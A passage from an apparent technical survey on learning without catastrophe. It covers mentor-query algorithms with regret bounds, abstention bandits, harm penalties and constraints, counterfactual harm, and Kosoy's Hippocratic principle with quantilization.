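The agent never observes its payoffs. People can observe whether a catastrophe happened, and sometimes that one nearly did, but not how likely it was. A driver who runs a red light without crashing, for example, doesn't learn whether the chance of a crash was one in ten or one in ten thousand. Everything the agent learns about safety therefore comes from the mentor. The payoffs also cannot influence what the agent does, so a guarantee for this agent covers at once every payoff function that meets the assumptions.

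### Local generalization

To act without asking, the agent needs some reason to believe that what the mentor did before is safe now. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization. For some number L, and for any two inputs x and x′,

|μₜ(x, m(x)) − μₜ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

The first payoff is for doing what the mentor would do now, and the second is for doing what the mentor did on the other input. The closer the two inputs are, the less the two payoffs can differ.

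The follow-up paper by Plaut and colleagues gives the example of a spot on an X-ray. A 3-millimeter spot probably carries about the same cancer risk as a 3.1-millimeter one. If L is 0.1 per millimeter and the mentor ordered a biopsy for the larger spot, then ordering one for the smaller spot is at most 0.01 less safe than whatever the mentor would do.

The inequality always holds when the mentor would take the same action on both inputs, because the left side is then zero, so it only restricts pairs of inputs on which the mentor would act differently. If the mentor sends patients home when a spot is smaller than 3 millimeters and operates when it is larger, both choices must be nearly equally safe for a spot close to 3 millimeters. If the danger jumps at that size, the assumption may fail. Encoding the inputs so that spots on either side of the threshold are far apart could restore it. The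 agent doesn't need this encoding or L, as long as it is given the distance from the current input to the nearest relevant earlier one.

Some assumption of this kind is necessary. Suppose the payoff is 1 when the agent agrees with the mentor and 0 otherwise, so that a single disagreement is fatal. Plaut and colleagues show that an agent that asks only occasionally cannot reliably avoid disagreeing, even when the mentor's policy is simple by the usual standards.

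### Why a few queries are not enough in general

Local generalization alone does not make the problem solvable. For any algorithm whose number of queries is sublinear, the worst-case expected regret goes to 1 as T grows. A regret of 1 means the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is certain to cause it. The worst-case expected regret goes to 1 even if the inputs are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and the agent knows L and all the inputs in advance.

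The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into f equal sections. In each section, a coin flip determines which of two actions is safe. The safe action has a payoff of 1 throughout the section. The other action's payoff falls linearly from 1 at each end to 1 − L/(2f) at the midpoint. Because both actions are harmless at the ends, the safe action can differ from one section to the next without violating local generalization. A query therefore reveals the safe action only in its own section.

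For the agent to do badly, the number of sections, f, must be much larger than the number of queries, so that the agent has to guess in most sections. But a larger f also makes each wrong guess less harmful. If f equals T and L is 1, an agent that is wrong in every round still survives with a probability of at least about 61 percent. The proof therefore sets f to roughly the square root of the product of T and the number of queries, which lies between them.

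For example, suppose the agent makes 10,000 queries in a million rounds. There are then 100,000 sections, and at least 90,000 of them contain no query. The agent guesses wrong in about half of the rounds in those sections, or about 450,000 rounds, and with L = 1 a wrong action has an average risk of 2.5 in a million. The agent's chance of survival is therefore roughly a third. With 100 million queries in a trillion rounds, its chance of survival is about 4 in a million. The mentor is certain to survive in both cases.

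### Which mentors an agent can learn from

In this construction, the mentor's policy can be any pattern of actions across the sections, and the number of possible patterns grows without limit. Ordinary online learning, where no mistake is catastrophic, is also impossible if the correct actions can follow any pattern at all. Plaut and colleagues therefore ask what happens in the cases where ordinary online learning works. They assume that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and they measure the complexity of that class by a number d, which is one of two standard dimensions:

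- The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which policies in the class can assign two actions in every possible combination.
- The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best learner by choosing the inputs one at a time, when some policy in the class is always right.

A finite Littlestone dimension is enough for any sequence of inputs, while a finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are σ-smooth. Inputs are σ-smooth if the opponent can choose only the probability distribution each input is drawn from, and that distribution makes no set of inputs more than 1/σ times as likely as a uniform distribution would.

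The difference matters even for the class of policies that operate on every spot above some size. Its VC dimension is 1, because no such policy operates on a smaller spot while leaving a larger one alone. But its Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an opponent can always choose a size between the largest spot known not to need an operation and the smallest one known to need it, and force mistake after mistake. Smooth inputs prevent this because the opponent cannot keep placing spots in an ever narrower gap. Plaut and colleagues handle some classes of this kind without smoothness, but they leave open whether a finite VC dimension is always enough.

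### Hedge with a test for familiarity

Their algorithm combines Hedge with a rule for asking about unfamiliar inputs. A small number ε, which the designer chooses before the run, sets both the probability of a random query, p = 1/√(εT), and the distance within which an input counts as familiar, r = ε^(1/n). With two possible actions, it works as follows:

1. Replace the class of policies, which may be infinite, with a finite list that approximates every policy in it. Give each policy on the list a weight of 1.
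2. In each round, query the mentor with probability p. After such a query, lower the weight of every policy that would have chosen a different action.
3. If there was no random query, draw a policy with Hedge's probabilities and look up the action it recommends.
4. Search the memory for the nearest input on which the mentor chose this same action. If there is none within distance r, query the mentor, take the mentor's action, and store the input with the answer.
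5. Otherwise, take the recommended action.

The search in step 4 covers only cases where the mentor took the recommended action. For example, if the drawn policy recommends sending a patient home, the case does not count as familiar just because the mentor operated on a similar patient.

### Limiting the number of mistakes and their cost

Hedge makes a mistake when the policy it draws disagrees with the mentor. The list contains a policy that matches the mentor's perfectly or nearly so, so the best policy on the list makes few mistakes or none. Hedge's regret against that policy is then roughly the number of mistakes Hedge makes, and a bound on the regret also limits the mistakes. Matteo Russo and co-authors had already analyzed this version of Hedge, which learns only from random queries. When the Littlestone dimension is d, the expected number of mistakes is at most of order dTε ln T.

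Step 4 limits how bad a mistake can be. The agent acts alone only if the mentor has taken the same action on some input within distance r. By local generalization, that action is at most Lr less safe than the mentor's action would be on the current input.

The last step goes from single rounds to the whole run. If each of the agent's payoffs is at most the mentor's, and all of them lie between 0 and 1, the difference between the two products is at most the sum of the differences. In the example with ten departures, the products differ by 0.096 and the sums by 0.10. Therefore

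regret ≤ number of mistakes × Lr.

The same bound holds when regret adds payoffs instead of multiplying them. In the follow-up paper, this additive regret represents the total irreversible damage, which suits harms that can happen more than once.

The algorithm makes three kinds of queries. About pT = √(T/ε) of them are random. Others are about unfamiliar inputs on which the drawn policy was wrong, and there can be no more of these than there are mistakes. In the rest, the drawn policy was right but had no similar case to support it. Any two of these inputs with the same mentor action must be more than r apart, so only a limited number fit into the space, on the order of 1/ε if the inputs lie within a distance of 1 of each other.

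### A million rounds in one dimension and in ten

Setting ε = T^(−2n/(2n+1)) balances these quantities. Regret is then at most of order

dL T^(−1/(2n+1)) ln T,

and the leading term in the number of queries is T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). This table shows the result for inputs that consist of a single number, with d, L and all other constants set to 1.

| Rounds | Mistakes | Cost of each mistake | Regret | Random queries |
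|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,400 | 0.0001 | 0.14 | 100,000 |
| 1 billion | 21,000 | 0.000001 | 0.021 | 32 million |
| 1 trillion | 280,000 | 0.00000001 | 0.0028 | 10 billion |

Total regret can go to zero as the planned run gets longer. A designer who plans for a longer run chooses a smaller ε, so the agent accepts only closer matches as familiar. The agent makes more mistakes in a longer run, but the regret from each one falls faster than their number grows. Within a single run, total regret doesn't shrink, because later successes can't undo a risk already taken.

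Over a million rounds, the agent queries the mentor in about a tenth of them, and its chance of causing a catastrophe is at most 14 percentage points higher than the mentor's. This would be a poor guarantee for a surgical robot. The bound falls to 1 percentage point only when the agent runs for about 13 billion rounds and makes about 260 million random queries.

The actual constants and logarithmic factors make these figures worse. For a Littlestone dimension of 1, the proof's explicit constants give 0.30 instead of 0.14 at a million rounds. For smooth inputs and a finite VC dimension, the general bound has an extra factor of ln(1/ε), about 9.2 here. This raises 0.14 to about 1.3, which is uninformative because regret can never exceed 1.

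With ten numbers per input, which is few for describing a patient or a street, the bound on regret is too large to be informative even in the more favorable case. At a million rounds it is about 7.2. The algorithm would make only about 27 mistakes, but it would have to accept inputs as familiar at a distance of 0.27, so each mistake could add 27 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. A smaller distance would require too many queries, because the number of separate regions where the agent needs an example grows exponentially with n. The random queries alone number about 720,000. The bound would fall below 1 only after about 4 × 10⁴¹ rounds.

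The algorithm is also computationally infeasible for all but the simplest policy classes. It keeps a weight for every policy on its list, which can contain up to about 2 × 10⁵⁴ policies for a Littlestone dimension of 10 and a million rounds. When there are more than two actions, Plaut and colleagues run a separate copy of the algorithm for each action to predict whether the mentor would take it. This multiplies the bounds by the number of actions.

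The theorem shows that an agent can learn by asking for help instead of by trial and error. If an agent can learn a class of policies when mistakes are harmless, it can also learn that class when mistakes are catastrophic, as long as it has a mentor and local generalization holds. The theorem guarantees only that the agent will do as well as its mentor, whereas Kosoy's agent can eventually do better than its advisor.

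### Earning reward as well as avoiding catastrophe

The regret in this theorem still compares the agent with a mentor placed in whatever position the agent has reached. Plaut and colleagues ended the ICML paper by asking whether an agent could achieve low regret in an MDP with irreversible actions and no resets, while asking for help ever more rarely. They published an answer in 2026, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*), which compares the agent with a mentor that follows its own path.

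The proof consists of three reductions, each turning a guarantee for one problem into a guarantee for a harder one. The simplest case shows how they combine. In this case, the state is described by a single number, the Littlestone dimension is 1, L = 1 and there are a million rounds.

1. *From constant feedback to occasional queries.* Start with an ordinary learner that sees the mentor's action after every round. Let it see the answer, and learn from it, only in a random selection of about k rounds out of T. Its regret is then at most T/k times what it would be over k rounds with full feedback. In the simplest case, a learner exists that makes at most one mistake with full feedback. With k = 31,600, the new learner makes at most about 32 mistakes on average.
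2. *From ordinary mistakes to catastrophes.* Add the test for familiarity, and query the mentor whenever it fails. If the agent accepts states within a distance of 0.001 as familiar, each mistake adds at most 0.001 to the total risk, so the total is at most about 0.032.
3. *From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward.* Keep the same algorithm. If its additive regret in the catastrophe model is at most R, its regret on reward in the MDP is at most (T + 1)R, or about 32,000 out of a possible million.

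These steps work for any learner that meets their conditions, whereas the ICML proof covered only one algorithm. The learner needs unusually low regret, because the typical regret of order √T with full feedback would be too high for the last step. Plaut and colleagues get better rates because the mentor's policy belongs to the known class, so some policy in that class predicts the mentor perfectly.

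### Why avoiding every catastrophe is enough

The third reduction relies on the second step's guarantee covering every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. Avoiding catastrophe in one particular environment is not enough for high reward, since a car that never leaves the garage avoids every crash but takes nobody anywhere. However, the agent behaves the same way whichever payoff function is the true one, and under some of them staying in the garage is the catastrophe. The agent can be safe under all of them only by having nearly the same effects on the world as the mentor.

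One suitable payoff function compares the agent's action with the mentor's action in the same state. The payoff is 1 minus the largest difference, over all sets of next states, between a set's probability under the two actions. The mentor's payoff is then always 1, and the agent's additive regret is the sum of these differences over the run. If this sum is at most R, then in any round the agent's chance of being in any given set of states is within R of the mentor's, because each round adds at most its own difference to the gap.

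In the Heaven or Hell problem, suppose the mentor always goes to Heaven and R is 0.032. The agent then has at most a 3.2 percent chance of being in Hell in any round. This lowers expected reward by at most 0.032 per round, or TR over the whole run, which is the state-based part of regret. The action-based part, the reward lost through different actions in the agent's own states, adds at most another R if the rewards also satisfy local generalization. A variant of the theorem drops this condition on the rewards, but all versions require the transition probabilities to satisfy local generalization.

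The resulting regret on reward is sublinear, not subconstant, because a small chance of being in Hell lowers expected reward in every remaining round. The chance of catastrophe still goes to zero. Traps are inescapable, so the chance that the agent has entered one by the last round equals its chance of being in one in that round, which is at most R higher than the mentor's. In the simplest case, R falls to 0.01 at 100 million rounds, with about a million random queries.

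### Rates and limits of the extension

The general bounds on regret and the number of queries both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), and the regret bound has an extra factor of d ln T + 1/σ for smooth states. For smooth states in one dimension, with constants set to 1, this allows a loss of about 470,000 over a million rounds. In ten dimensions the exponent is 21/22, and the random queries alone take up 53 percent of a million rounds. Plaut and colleagues call such bounds "only barely sublinear" when n is large. They expect that giving the agent recorded examples before it starts could improve the rates considerably, because it would no longer have to cover the whole space with queries.

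They do not consider the algorithm ready for practical use. Constructing the finite list of policies takes a lot of computation, and the agent must observe its state completely and know a class of policies that contains the mentor's policy.

The test for familiarity is a more serious difficulty. The proof assumes that the agent measures distances between states perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and no one knows how to build one. If the detector mistakes an unfamiliar state for a familiar one, the agent acts alone, and nothing limits the harm a mistake could do.

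Their agent also learns only from the mentor, while people often learn from bad experiences that fall short of disaster. Someone who survives serious food poisoning is usually more careful afterward. The model doesn't include this kind of learning, which could help an agent that has no mentor.

### Abstaining when there is no one to ask

A mentor may be too slow or too expensive to supervise every copy of a widely used system. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing. In each round, the agent observes an input and either commits, meaning it follows a policy it already has, or abstains. The reward is always 0 for abstaining, while for committing it is at most 1 and has no lower limit. The agent sees a noisy version of the reward when it commits and learns nothing when it abstains.

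The existing policy has a positive reward at one central input, and an input's distance from that center measures how unfamiliar it is. The reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance. Regret compares the agent with someone who knows, for every input, whether committing or abstaining is better.

Two impossibility results show how much caution the problem requires. In the first, the inputs come from a distribution where extreme values are so frequent that the average distance from the center is infinite. If the reward for committing is 1 minus L times the distance, any algorithm that always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret. Standard bandit algorithms do this because they begin by trying every action once.

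In the second result, all inputs lie at distance T. The reward for committing is either always 1 or always 1 − LT, and the agent can find out which only by committing. With L = 1 and T = 1,000 rounds, committing once adds 999 to the regret if the reward is bad, and always abstaining gives a regret of 1,000 if it is good. If the two cases are equally likely, every algorithm has an expected regret of at least about 500. An agent without a mentor therefore needs some inputs on which it can experiment at moderate risk.

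Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a ball of radius ln T around the center and always abstains outside it. It divides the inside into small cubes whose sides have length T^(−1/(n+2)). In each cube, the agent commits until the rewards it has seen there show, with high confidence, that committing is harmful. From then on it abstains in that cube. If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, its expected regret is at most of order

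(L + σ²) T^((n+1)/(n+2)) (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(distance ≥ ln T),

where σ here measures the noise in the rewards. The first term covers experiments and errors inside the ball. The second covers opportunities that the agent misses by abstaining outside it. Both are sublinear for any fixed distribution, although the second can be nearly linear when distant inputs are common.

Liaw and Plaut illustrate the algorithm with small simulations of up to 500,000 rounds, using single-number inputs. They compare it with always committing, always abstaining, and a standard bandit algorithm based on UCB. When the reward was 1 minus the input's distance from the center and extreme inputs were common, the standard algorithm had very high regret, while the cautious one learned to commit only near the center. When the inputs came from a bell curve, the standard algorithm also did well, because inputs far enough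 from the center to be dangerous were rare. The simulations used artificial data and included no other cautious algorithm, since Liaw and Plaut found none that allowed a fair comparison.

### Whether the abstention bound limits total harm

The bound is only sublinear, so total harm can still grow as the run gets longer. With one-dimensional inputs and all constants set to 1, the first term of the bound is about 1.9 million after a million rounds, 430 million after a billion and 76 billion after a trillion, while its average per round falls from 1.9 to 0.076.

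The harm really can grow this way, because the algorithm must commit at least once in a cube before it can rule that cube out. Suppose again that the reward is 1 minus the distance. Over a million rounds, the ball extends to a distance of 13.8, and the cubes, which in one dimension are short intervals, are 0.01 long. If inputs fall in all of them, the first commitments in the harmful intervals alone add up to a loss of about 16,400. Over a billion rounds, the ball is larger and the intervals are ten times shorter, so the loss from these first commitments rises to about 389,000.

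The algorithm does limit the expected loss in any single round. Inside the ball, a commitment can lose at most about L ln T. When L is 1, this limit is 13.8 if T is a million rounds and 27.6 if T is a trillion. But the radius of the ball does not depend on L, so if L is 1,000, a single permitted experiment could lose 13,800 when T is a million.

Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is absolutely irreparable. A loss of T in one round ruins a run of T rounds but hardly affects the average over a much longer run. The mentor let the agent learn about a dangerous action without taking it. An agent that can only commit or abstain has to cause some harm to learn about it, and the bound allows that harm if the run is long enough.

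## Choosing an objective that measures harm

A regret bound limits only what the score counts, which was the first of the five premises. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives an example of how hard that premise can be to meet. A disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the others, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills the others. Under either treatment, 80 percent of patients survive.

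The table gives the expected results for 1,000 patients, assuming that a drug's effect on a patient does not depend on whether the patient would have recovered without it.

| Policy | All deaths | Deaths from the drug | Deaths of patients who would have recovered untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 200 | 200 | 100 |

The columns are possible measures of harm, and they rank the policies differently. A designer also has to decide whether harm enters the objective as the whole score, a penalty subtracted from the reward, a separate limit, or a comparison with what would have happened otherwise.

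### Scoring harm alone

Suppose the score counts only deaths from the drug. A learner that never treats anyone then gets a perfect score, so a learner with zero regret may let 300 more patients die than necessary. A regret bound on this score would guarantee that the learner's drugs kill few more people than the competitor's, but it would guarantee nothing about how many patients the learner cures. A hospital that gets no benefit from the system will probably replace it with one that has no guarantee.

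Counting all deaths closes this loophole, because withholding treatment then scores worst. But treatments 1 and 2 get the same score, although doctors strongly prefer treatment 1, which never kills a patient who would have lived without it. In other tasks, such as delivering parcels, most of the benefit does not come from preventing harm, so a score that counts only harm gives the learner no reason to do the job.

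### Why a larger penalty is not enough

One remedy is to reward useful work and subtract a penalty for each harm, but a large penalty loosens the regret bound, which scales with the range of possible scores in a round. If harm matters far more than the work, the designer might subtract 1,000 for each harm when the reward in a round is at most 1. The score in a round then lies between −1,000 and 1, and Hedge's bound for ten actions and 10,000 rounds rises from 107 to about 107,400.

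To see how many harms this allows, separate the two parts of the score:

1,000 × (learner's harms − competitor's harms) + (competitor's reward − learner's reward) ≤ 107,400.

If the learner and the competitor earn the same reward, the learner can cause up to 107 more harms than the competitor. This limit rises if the learner earns more reward. The learner can earn at most 10,000 more than the competitor over the run, which would raise the limit to 117.

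| Penalty per harm | Extra harms allowed with equal reward | Extra harms allowed if the learner earns 10,000 more |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 118 | 1,118 |
| 100 | 108 | 208 |
| 1,000 | 107 | 117 |
| 1,000,000 | 107 | 107 |

A larger penalty makes it harder to trade harm for reward, but it does not reduce the other 107 harms, which the bound allows because the learner has to find out which actions are harmful. Another algorithm could not do much better. If harms occur as in the coin game, every algorithm has an expected regret of about 77 harms, whatever the penalty.

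The penalty also weakens the guarantee on reward. If the learner and the competitor do the same amount of harm, the bound allows the learner to earn 107,400 less than the competitor, although only 10,000 is available. The allowed shortfall is smaller than the total available reward only after about 1.15 million rounds.

A large penalty can help if the designer also knows that at least one action never does harm. That action's only loss is the reward it misses, which is small compared with the penalty, so the designer can use Freund and Schapire's bound for small losses. That bound limits the learner to about 19 harms in total with a penalty of 1,000, and to about 2.5 with a penalty of a million.

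### Bandits with catastrophes

The range problem is much worse for catastrophes. A model on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, starts from this problem and develops an idea of Jessica Taylor's. It defines an action's payoff as its reward minus r/τ, where r is the action's risk of catastrophe and τ is a risk tolerance that may be as small as 10⁻²⁰. A standard bandit algorithm such as EXP3 would then have a regret bound proportional to 1/τ, which is 10²⁰ at that tolerance.

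The model separates learning from acting. In a deployment round, the learner's action takes effect, and the learner does not observe the payoff. In an exploration round, the learner observes the action's reward and risk, but the action earns nothing and does no harm, for instance because people or a simulation evaluate it instead. The learner also caps the penalty at a number z in its own calculations. To make up for this, it explores more often when an action is riskier, with a probability of at least

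risk / (τz),

or 1 if this is greater than 1. An action whose penalty exceeds the cap therefore never takes effect, so the cap does not hide any harm.

If z is T^(1/6), regret and the number of exploration rounds both grow at most as T^(5/6), and neither depends on τ. With the constants set to 1, each is at most 100,000 over a million rounds. The model assumes that one action is always free of risk, so the competitor's total payoff is never negative. The learner's total penalty is therefore at most its reward plus its regret, or 1.1 million. Multiplying this by τ shows that the total risk of catastrophe is at most about 10⁻¹⁴.

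This removes the range problem, but the learner needs an estimate of each action's risk that is never too low and, over the whole run, not much too high. In the example, the learner has to explore every time the risk is above 10⁻¹⁹, and nobody can measure a probability that small by counting failures. The model's author concedes that these estimates would be very difficult to obtain. Assuming a risk-free action is also a problem for self-driving cars, which cannot avoid danger by staying still.

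### A limit on harm

Another approach is to set a limit on harm and maximize reward within it. In a constrained MDP, each action has a cost as well as a reward, and a policy must keep its expected total cost in each episode below a fixed limit. For example, a delivery robot might have to deliver as many parcels as possible while causing at most 0.1 expected collisions per day. The designer no longer has to decide how many parcels a collision is worth. Researchers prove two bounds, one on regret against the best policy within the limit and one on violation, the amount by which the learner exceeds the limit.

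A limit of 0.1 expected collisions per day allows 100 expected collisions in 1,000 days without any violation. The total violation also depends on how a theorem adds up the daily amounts. Suppose the robot causes 0.2 expected collisions on odd days and none on even days. Over 1,000 days, its total violation is zero if days below the limit can offset days above it, but 50 if only the excess counts, because it exceeds the limit by 0.1 on each of the 500 odd days.

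How much an algorithm can guarantee depends on what it knows at the start:

- If it knows a policy that stays below the limit with room to spare, it can achieve sublinear regret and respect the limit in every episode with high probability.
- If such a policy exists but the algorithm has to find it, regret can still be sublinear, and the total excess can stay below a constant.
- Without either assumption, there are algorithms that keep both regret and the total excess sublinear.

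In the first two cases, regret unavoidably depends on how far the known policy is below the limit on harm. Suppose the limit is 0.1 expected collisions per day, a robot knows a policy that causes 0.06, and an untested policy might cause as many as 1. The robot can try the untested policy on a random 4.3 percent of days and still be sure of staying within the limit. If the known policy causes 0.096 collisions, the robot can try the other policy on only 0.44 percent of days, so it learns about that policy about ten times more slowly.

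### Staying safe in every round

In *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, Sridharan and Yoo (2024) study a learner that must take a safe action in every round but does not know exactly which actions are safe. After each round, it learns the losses of all the actions but gets a noisy safety reading only for the action it took. Its regret is measured against the best single action that is safe in every round.

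For example, suppose a drug's toxic effect equals the dose in milligrams times an unknown sensitivity, and effects up to 10 are safe. Doctors already know that doses up to 10 mg are safe, so the sensitivity is at most 1. In fact it is 0.5, which makes doses up to 20 mg safe. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Keep every constraint function, here every value of the sensitivity, that fits the readings so far.
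2. Form an optimistic set of the actions that are safe under at least one remaining function, and a pessimistic set of the actions that are safe under all of them.
3. Let an ordinary low-regret algorithm recommend an action from the optimistic set.
4. Convert the recommendation into an action from the pessimistic set, and take that action.

If the readings show that the sensitivity is between 0.4 and 0.6, the optimistic set contains doses up to 25 mg and the pessimistic set contains doses up to 16.7 mg. When the algorithm in step 3 recommends 25 mg, the patient gets 16.7 mg. Once the range narrows to 0.49–0.51, the two limits are 20.4 mg and 19.6 mg, so caution lowers the dose by at most 0.8 mg.

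When an action is a list of d numbers and both the losses and the constraint are linear, regret is at most of order

(d/b) √T ln(T/(dδ)),

where b is the size of the actions that the learner knows to be safe at the start. The best earlier algorithm that Sridharan and Yoo know of for this problem had regret of order T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000.

The safety guarantee is much stronger than with a penalty. The probability that the learner takes any unsafe action during the run is at most 3δ. With d = 1 and a million rounds, lowering δ from one in a thousand to one in a billion raises the regret bound by only about 67 percent. The learner can be this safe because it can use readings from safe doses to learn which larger doses are also safe, without causing harm.

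This depends on the learner knowing in advance some actions that are safe in every situation and a class of functions that includes the true constraint. Readings from safe actions must also be informative about other actions. If the drug suddenly becomes poisonous at 18 mg, contrary to the assumed formula, the algorithm may give 19.6 mg. The theorem also doesn't cover actions that change which situations arise later and how dangerous they are. Sridharan and Yoo leave such problems to future work.

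### When safety prevents learning

Suppose zero is the only dose known to be safe. A zero dose gives a reading of zero whatever the sensitivity, so the learner learns nothing about the sensitivity and has to withhold the drug forever. Its regret grows linearly even if a moderate dose would have been safe and effective.

Sridharan and Yoo prove a general version. Suppose a learner starts with a set of actions it knows are safe, and even exact readings for all of them would not prove any other action safe. Suppose also that each action in the set loses at least c more per round than the best safe action. If the learner has to stay safe in every round, its regret over T rounds is at least cT. With c = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, the regret is at least 1,000.

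They also show when a learner will get stuck in such a set. They measure difficulty as the loss that step 4 adds, minus a credit for what the chosen action reveals about the constraint. In a simplified problem with fixed losses, if this measure stays above zero on average as the run gets longer, no algorithm can be safe in every round and also have sublinear regret.

The conflict disappears if the learner only has to be safe on average. It can then follow the optimistic recommendations directly, and both its regret and its total violation are sublinear under the usual assumptions. In the drug example, such a learner would find the right dose by giving some patients too much. *Optimistic Safety for Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Constraints* (Hutchinson, Chen and Alizadeh, 2025) cites results in which regret and total violation both grow as √T when the constraints vary randomly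 from round to round.

### Harm compared with a default

A constraint or a penalty still needs a measure of harm. Counting deaths from the drug overstates the harm of treatment 2, because the disease would have killed half of those patients anyway. Richens and colleagues instead compare what happened to a person with what would have happened under a default action, such as giving no treatment:

harm = E[max(0, utility under the default − actual utility)].

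The average is over what might have happened under the default, given everything that did happen. The maximum keeps a benefit to one patient from canceling a harm to another.

If survival has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, treatment 1 has an expected harm of zero. Treatment 2 kills 20 percent of patients, half of whom would have recovered, so its expected harm is 0.1. It also saves more of the patients who would have died, with an expected benefit of 0.4 compared with 0.3 for treatment 1. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, so the two treatments can't be told apart by survival statistics.

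Richens and colleagues propose subtracting a multiple of this harm from the utility. An agent that maximizes the result never chooses an action if another one is less harmful and at least as good for the person overall. They prove that no objective based only on observed situations, actions and outcomes can guarantee this if the person cares enough about the outcome and there are at least two alternatives to the default. For every such objective, some change in the outcome probabilities makes a needlessly harmful action score best, even if the system retrains after the change.

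They also applied their measure to a model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, built from trial data. Compared with the dose that gave the greatest expected improvement in symptoms, a lower dose reduced expected harm by 90 percent and the improvement by only 2 percent.

A regret bound on such a score could guarantee that the learner does little more harm, relative to the default, than its competitor. But a heavy weight on harm widens the range of the score, as any other penalty does. Nobody can observe the score either, because no one can see the same patient both treated and untreated. Survival rates of 50 percent without treatment and 80 percent with treatment 2 are compatible with any harm from 0 to 0.2, depending on how many of the patients the drug kills would have died anyway. The designer has to supply a causal model to determine the harm. If that model underestimates harm by 0.01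 per patient, the system may harm 100 of 10,000 patients without recording it.

The choice of default matters just as much. A system that never treats anyone has an expected harm of zero if the default is no treatment, but 0.3 per patient if the default is treatment 1. Richens and colleagues suggest using standard clinical practice as the default when judging negligence.

Philosophers have objected that comparing outcomes in this way sometimes gives the wrong answer. For example, if a doctor poisons a patient whom a nurse would otherwise have poisoned an hour later, the comparison shows almost no harm, because the patient would have died either way. Richens and colleagues reply that a more detailed causal analysis resolves such cases, and they offer a version of their definition that accounts for how the action led to the outcome.

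A rival causal definition appeared after they published their results. In its simplest form, an action is harmful if it leaves someone below a default level of utility and another action would have left that person better off. They object that this definition classifies some harmless actions as harmful and is too hard to compute for anything but simple models. For instance, it cannot be used for their model of drug doses.

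### The Hippocratic principle

In 2021, Kosoy proposed the Hippocratic principle, under which an AI system should not make things worse, in expectation according to the user's own beliefs, than they would be if the user handled them without it. She argues that someone who has a system that satisfies the principle can either run it or keep looking for a better design, and that running it is at least as good, as far as the user can tell.

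The formal version is close to a Bayesian regret bound with the user as the competitor. The AI assigns probabilities to a range of hypotheses about the user and the world. For each one, compare the expected value, as the user judges it, of letting the user work alone with that of letting the AI follow its policy. The principle requires

E[max(0, user's expected value − AI's expected value)] ≤ ε,

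where the outer average is over the hypotheses, and ε is a small number. This has to hold whenever the outcome is measured.

The maximum makes the requirement stricter than ordinary Bayesian regret. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely, and the AI improves the outcome by 0.5 under one and worsens it by 0.4 under the other. Its Bayesian regret is −0.05, but the left side of the principle is 0.2, because the gain under one hypothesis does not offset the loss under the other.

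An AI that always delegates to the user satisfies the principle perfectly but is useless. Kosoy therefore treats the principle as a constraint, and the AI maximizes the user's expected utility subject to that constraint.

### Timelines and likely human behavior

Kosoy also sketched a protocol that could satisfy the principle while outperforming the user. She later noted that her first version was not entirely right and linked to a better one. Byrnes explains the idea in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*. The user is working on a difficult task and shares one output channel, such as a keyboard, with the AI.

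1. The user regularly reports a timeline, which gives her chances of having succeeded or failed within an hour, a day, a month and so on if she continues alone.
2. The AI delegates often at first. By watching, it learns what she tends to do and how her reports change afterward.
3. The AI draws a few samples of what she might do in the next hour, and predicts the report she would make after each.
4. It picks the sample with the most favorable predicted report. If it can show that this improves her chances despite the added risk, it acts for that hour. Otherwise it delegates.
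5. After the hour, it repeats the process with her new report.

Step 4 is a form of quantilization, choosing at random among the best few of many options instead of taking the best one. Byrnes uses Russian roulette to show why it is needed. Suppose the user once played a round during an hour when the AI had delegated to her, and survived. An AI that copies whatever it has seen her do might sign her up repeatedly. An AI that searches for the most favorable report might also choose roulette every time, if it wrongly predicts that she will be pleased with the result.

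Suppose the user correctly reports a 99 percent chance of getting through the next hour without disaster. Each sample of her likely behavior then has at most a 1 percent chance of leading to disaster. The AI can choose a disastrous sample only if at least one of the five is disastrous, so Byrnes puts the risk at no more than 5 percent. The exact limit is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9 percent, and it holds even if the AI always mistakes a disastrous sample for the best one.

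An AI that quantilizes over the best fraction φ of the user's likely behavior is at most 1/φ times as likely as the user to take any given action. If the user would cause a harm with probability p, the AI causes it with probability at most p/φ. This bound holds even for harms that nobody thought to include in the objective, but it is small only when p is much smaller than φ.

Whether the AI should act depends on what the user gains in return. Suppose she has a 30 percent chance of eventual success if she gets through the next hour, so her overall chance if the AI delegates is 0.99 × 0.30, or 29.7 percent. If the AI's choice would raise the 30 percent to 35 percent, her overall chance becomes at least 0.95 × 0.35, or 33.3 percent, and the AI acts. If the choice would raise the 30 percent only to 31 percent, her guaranteed overall chance is 29.5 percent, and the AI delegates.

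The samples have to cover short periods because the user of such a system will often expect to fail eventually. Multiplying a 70 percent chance of eventual failure by five gives no useful limit, but she may still be confident of getting through the next hour. But the added risk accumulates. After 20 such hours, the chance of disaster could be as high as 64 percent, compared with 18 percent if she had worked alone. Each hour therefore has to bring enough improvement to justify its risk.

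### If the user is wrong

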